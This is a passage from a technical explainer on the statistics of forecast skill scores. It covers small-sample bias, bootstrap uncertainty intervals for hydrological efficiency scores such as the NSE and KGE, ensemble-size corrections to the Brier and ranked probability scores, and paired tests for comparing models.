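On any one test set, the bias is much smaller than the chance error, but averaging over many sites reduces only the chance error. With 20 independent forecasts at each of 1,000 sites, the average skill would have a standard deviation of 0.017 but would still be about −0.11. Adding the losses across sites before dividing would reduce the bias to −0.0001.

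In practice, the errors of the model and the reference are usually correlated, since a surprising outcome tends to make both errors larger. If the two errors in Wheatcroft's example had a correlation of ρ, the bias would be multiplied by 1 − ρ². With ρ = 0.8, the expected skill for ten forecasts would be −0.09 instead of −0.25.

Wheatcroft also simulated two systems that forecast probabilities. For each event, both forecasts were drawn at random between 0 and 1, and a coin toss decided which one was the true probability, so the systems were equally good in the long run. In small samples, the skill forms of the Brier and logarithmic scores were biased, but the difference between the systems' average losses showed no sign of bias. For the Brier score, the approximation above gives a bias of about −1.24/N, or −0.06 for 20 forecasts.

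Wheatcroft therefore proposes reporting the difference between the two average losses, called "relative skill". This difference is unbiased because both averages are. Like any raw loss, however, it gives the most variable rivers the most weight when averaged across rivers. Dividing each river's difference by a number fixed in advance, as in the low-effort NSE, would reduce this problem without reintroducing the bias.

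### How a small reference loss widens the interval

Chance error in the reference's loss matters most when that loss is small. Suppose that a model's loss is exactly 1 and that the reference's loss is uncertain by 0.5 in either direction:

| Reference loss | Range of skill | Width of the range | Range of the loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ± 0.5 | 0.78 to 0.82 | 0.04 | 3.5 to 4.5 |
| 2 ± 0.5 | 0.33 to 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
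| 1 ± 0.5 | −1.00 to 0.33 | 1.33 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

The range of the loss difference is 1 wide in every row, but the range of skill becomes more than 30 times wider. By the last row, the skill range also extends much further below the central estimate of 0 than above it.

When both losses are uncertain, the standard error of the skill is approximately the standard error of the mean of L − R·Lref across forecasts, divided by L̄ref, where R is the estimated loss ratio. The skill estimate becomes unreliable when the mean reference loss is small compared with its own chance variation, as on a river with nearly constant flow. A small reference loss is not a problem by itself, because an easy test set often makes the numerator small too.

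### How a few floods can determine the NSE

Even ten years of daily flow, about 3,650 days, can leave a large sampling error in estimated skill, because a few days can account for most of the squared error. Knoben, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How many models do we need to simulate hydrologic processes*, cite a basin in which 10 of about 4,000 time steps produced about 70% of a model's total error. In many US basins, fewer than 20 days in 15 years produced half of the total error.

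Clark, Vogel and colleagues (2021), in *The abuse of popular performance metrics in hydrologic modeling*, measured how uncertain this makes the NSE and the KGE, using simulations for 671 basins across the contiguous United States. They used the bootstrap, as *fev-bench* does, but resampled whole years instead of tasks. For each basin, they drew years until the new record was as long as the original, recalculated the scores, and repeated this 1,000 times. In most basins, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile was wider than 0.10 for both scores, and hydrologists often treat smaller differences as meaningful.

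*Using gumboot* (Clark and Shook, 2025), a guide to the software for this method, gives an example with an NSE of 0.55 and a range of about 0.47 to 0.63. The estimated bias was at most 0.002, much smaller than the standard error of 0.048. The range had its own standard error of 0.035, which the software estimates from how much the range depends on individual years.

Clark and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to the heavy tails of the squared errors, meaning that extremely large values are much more common than they would be under a normal distribution. To see how one flood can matter so much, suppose that a record has nine ordinary years and one flood year. Each ordinary year adds 10 to the sum of squared errors and 75 to the sum of squared deviations from the mean, while the flood year adds 210 and 325. The NSE is 1 − 300/1,000 = 0.70, and the flood year contributes 70% of the error.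 A bootstrap record can contain the flood year any number of times. Ignoring small changes in the mean flow, the results are:

| Copies of the flood year | Chance | NSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0.87 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.60 |
| 3 or more | 7% | 0.53 or lower |

The 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.53 to 0.87. A weakness of the bootstrap is that it can only reuse floods in the record. If the flood had come just after the record ended, ten ordinary years would have given an NSE of 0.87 and a range of zero width.

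### Better estimates of the long-run NSE

Hydrologists used the NSE for decades without a documented way to test its statistical significance. In *Evaluation of the Nash–Sutcliffe Efficiency Index*, McCuen, Knight and Cutter (2006) provided an approximate sampling distribution, with hypothesis tests and confidence intervals. They found that outliers, a constant bias and timing errors can each strongly affect the score. The time interval between recordings seemed to matter little unless the sample was small.

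Lamontagne, Barber and Vogel (2020), in *Improved Estimators of Model Performance Efficiency for Skewed Hydrologic Data*, studied the chance error with simulations based on 447 watersheds. They defined the efficiency as a property of the underlying probability distribution, so they could compare each estimate with a known true value. The NSE was generally unbiased but varied enormously from one sample to the next, because daily flow is very skewed and follows a yearly cycle. This is consistent with Wheatcroft's result, which concerns small samples and independent errors. The bias can be negligible with a long record, or when model errors and flow variation are both large in the same years.

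Calculating the NSE from the logarithms of the flow almost eliminated the variation between samples, but the estimates were much too high. Taking logarithms reduces the influence of floods, so the resulting score does not measure the same thing as the NSE of the original flows.

Lamontagne and colleagues instead assume that observed and simulated flows jointly follow a log-normal distribution whose parameters differ from month to month. Estimating the efficiency from this fitted distribution gives considerably better results than the NSE and slightly better ones than the KGE. The method uses data from ordinary days to estimate how large the rare errors are likely to be. This requires an assumption about the tail of the distribution, where there are few data to check it. If a river's worst floods come from a different process, such as hurricanes, ordinary days may provide little information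 about them.

### Bias from small ensembles

Probability forecasts from ensembles have another bias, which depends on the number of simulations. If 2 of 5 simulations predict rain, the usual forecast is 0.4, but a larger ensemble from the same model might have given 0.3. This sampling noise makes the forecasts worse on average, and testing them on more days does not reduce the bias.

Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size*, give the size of the effect. Let Q be the probability that each simulation predicts the event, and let the m simulations be independent. The share that predict the event has mean Q and variance Q(1 − Q)/m. As in the earlier split of expected squared error, this variance adds directly to the loss:

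expected Brier score = score with unlimited members + average of Q(1 − Q)/m

The ranked probability score extends the Brier score to ordered categories, such as cold, normal and warm. It adds up the squared errors of the cumulative probabilities, which in this example are the probability of cold and the probability of cold or normal. A forecast of the climatological probabilities has no sampling noise, so it has an unfair advantage as the reference. If all m members of an ensemble are random draws from climatology, the expected ranked probability skill score is −1/m, which is −0.2 with five members and −0.02 with 50.

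Müller, Appenzeller and colleagues explored two remedies for the bias in *A Debiased Ranked Probability Skill Score to Evaluate Probabilistic Ensemble Forecasts* (2005). The first was to replace the squared differences with other powers. Absolute differences would remove the bias, because the loss for a 0-or-1 outcome is then linear in the stated probability, so noise in that probability averages out. But that loss is improper, since it rewards forecasters for rounding their probabilities to 0 or 1. The second remedy was to give the reference the same sampling error, by repeatedly drawing m values from the historical record and using their frequencies as the climatological forecast.

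Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller (2007), in *The discrete Brier and ranked probability skill scores*, replaced this random drawing with a formula. They calculate the extra loss D that a random m-member ensemble would have, and add it to the loss of climatology:

corrected skill = 1 − L̄/(L̄ref + D)

For the Brier score, D is p(1 − p)/m, where p is the climatological probability. Tippett (2008) shows in *Comment on “The Discrete Brier and Ranked Probability Skill Scores”* that D is the expected loss of climatology divided by m, so the correction multiplies that loss by 1 + 1/m. Tippett also proves that if the forecasts are reliable, the corrected score is an unbiased estimate of the skill the ensemble would have with unlimited members.

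If they are not reliable, the correction can mislead. In the earlier rain example, the true probability is 0.3 or 0.7. The table shows what happens to four forecasting models with five members each:

| Probability from unlimited members | Skill with unlimited members | Uncorrected skill, five members | Corrected skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0 | −0.07 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.16 |
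| 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.11 |

The correction is exact for the reliable model, which forecasts probabilities of 0.3 or 0.7. It overestimates the skill of the overconfident models, and for the one that forecasts 0.1 or 0.9, the corrected score is further from the true skill than the uncorrected score is. Tippett found the same pattern in simulations with three categories.

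Ferro and colleagues describe a correction that does not require reliable forecasts. It uses the ensemble itself to estimate the extra loss as the average of Q̂(1 − Q̂)/(m − 1), where Q̂ is the share of members that predict the event, and subtracts this from the Brier score. This would recover the correct long-run skill in all four rows. The correction requires at least two members, which must be exchangeable, meaning that relabelling them would make no difference. For the continuous ranked probability score, the extra loss is the average absolute difference between two members, divided by 2m.

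Whether to correct the score depends on what it is for. The uncorrected score is appropriate for someone who will use the five-member forecasts, because the noise is part of those forecasts. A developer comparing two models needs the correction if the models' ensembles differ in size. The reliable model in the table, for example, would have an expected skill of 0.08 with 10 members and 0.14 with 50. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014), which derives a correction for the logarithmic score, likewise recommends correcting when ensemble sizes differ or when the aim is to evaluate the distribution from which the ensemble is drawn.

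### Testing whether one model is better

The NSE and KGE intervals are wide enough to cast doubt on many published rankings. Knoben and colleagues compared 36 models in 555 US basins, on ten years of data that were not used to tune the models. Nearly every model had the highest KGE in at least one basin. The researchers counted a model as equivalent to the best one in a basin if its KGE fell within the best model's bootstrap range. By this standard, one model was equivalent to the best in 362 basins, and a set of four models included the best or an equivalent in 95% of basins. On Millers Creek in Texas, where a few irregular floods dominate the record, all 36 models were equivalent.

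These results are a good reason not to choose a model because of a small lead in KGE. But a score inside another model's range does not show that the models are equally good, because the same flood can lower both scores. In the flood example, suppose a second model has 20% less squared error in every year. Its NSE is 0.76, well within the first model's range of 0.53 to 0.87. Yet it wins in every bootstrap record:

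| Copies of the flood year | First model's NSE | Second model's NSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

A comparison of two models should therefore keep their errors paired by drawing the same years for both and recording the difference each time. The same applies when comparing a model with its reference forecast.

The years also have to be drawn whole. Errors on successive days are usually similar, so drawing single days would treat the record as containing far more information than it does. If the correlation between successive daily losses is 0.9 and fades by the same factor each day, 3,650 days contain only about as much information as 190 independent ones, and an interval that ignores this is less than a quarter of the correct width. Clark and Shook use one-year blocks because these preserve both the correlation and the seasons.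 For weather forecasts at many stations, the stations should also be kept together, since one storm can affect them all.

The loss difference is the natural quantity to test. Wheatcroft recommends applying the bootstrap to it and warns that a similar test on skill scores would find the reference superior too often. This problem can affect tests based on the average skill, but not a test that counts how many bootstrap records favour the model, because the skill is positive exactly when the loss difference is, if the optimal loss is zero.

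When errors have heavy tails, a standard significance test can miss a real improvement even if the errors are paired. In the example, the second model reduces the squared error by 2 in each ordinary year and by 42 in the flood year. The average reduction is 6 with a standard error of 4, so the t-statistic is 1.5, below the 2.26 needed for significance at the 5% level. But the model improved in all ten years, which would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 trials if improvement and deterioration were equally likely and the years were independent. The bootstrap range for the average reduction is 2 to 14. The second model is therefore fairly clearly better, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. *Hypothesis Testing for the Difference between Two Nash–Sutcliffe Efficiencies* (2024) provides a test that uses a formula instead of resampling, but it assumes that a simple linear regression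 relates observed to simulated flow, and a few extreme floods could violate that assumption.

Some comparisons are clear despite sampling error. In *Benchmarking large-domain model performance under sampling uncertainty*, Gründemann, Knoben and colleagues compared the US National Water Model with simple benchmarks, such as seasonal climatology, in about 4,900 basins. They used up to 37 years of data to calculate bootstrap ranges for the KGE of the model and the best benchmark. The ranges did not overlap in about 70% of basins, and the benchmark was better in many of these. However, choosing the best benchmark after seeing the results favours the benchmarks, because the highest of many scores is usually partly due to luck.

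A report of a skill score should include its uncertainty interval, the block size used to calculate that interval, and the reference's loss. A skill of 0.2 could mean a reduction in MSE from 10 to 8 or from 0.10 to 0.08. If the gauge measures flow only to within 0.3, the smaller reduction may just be measurement error.
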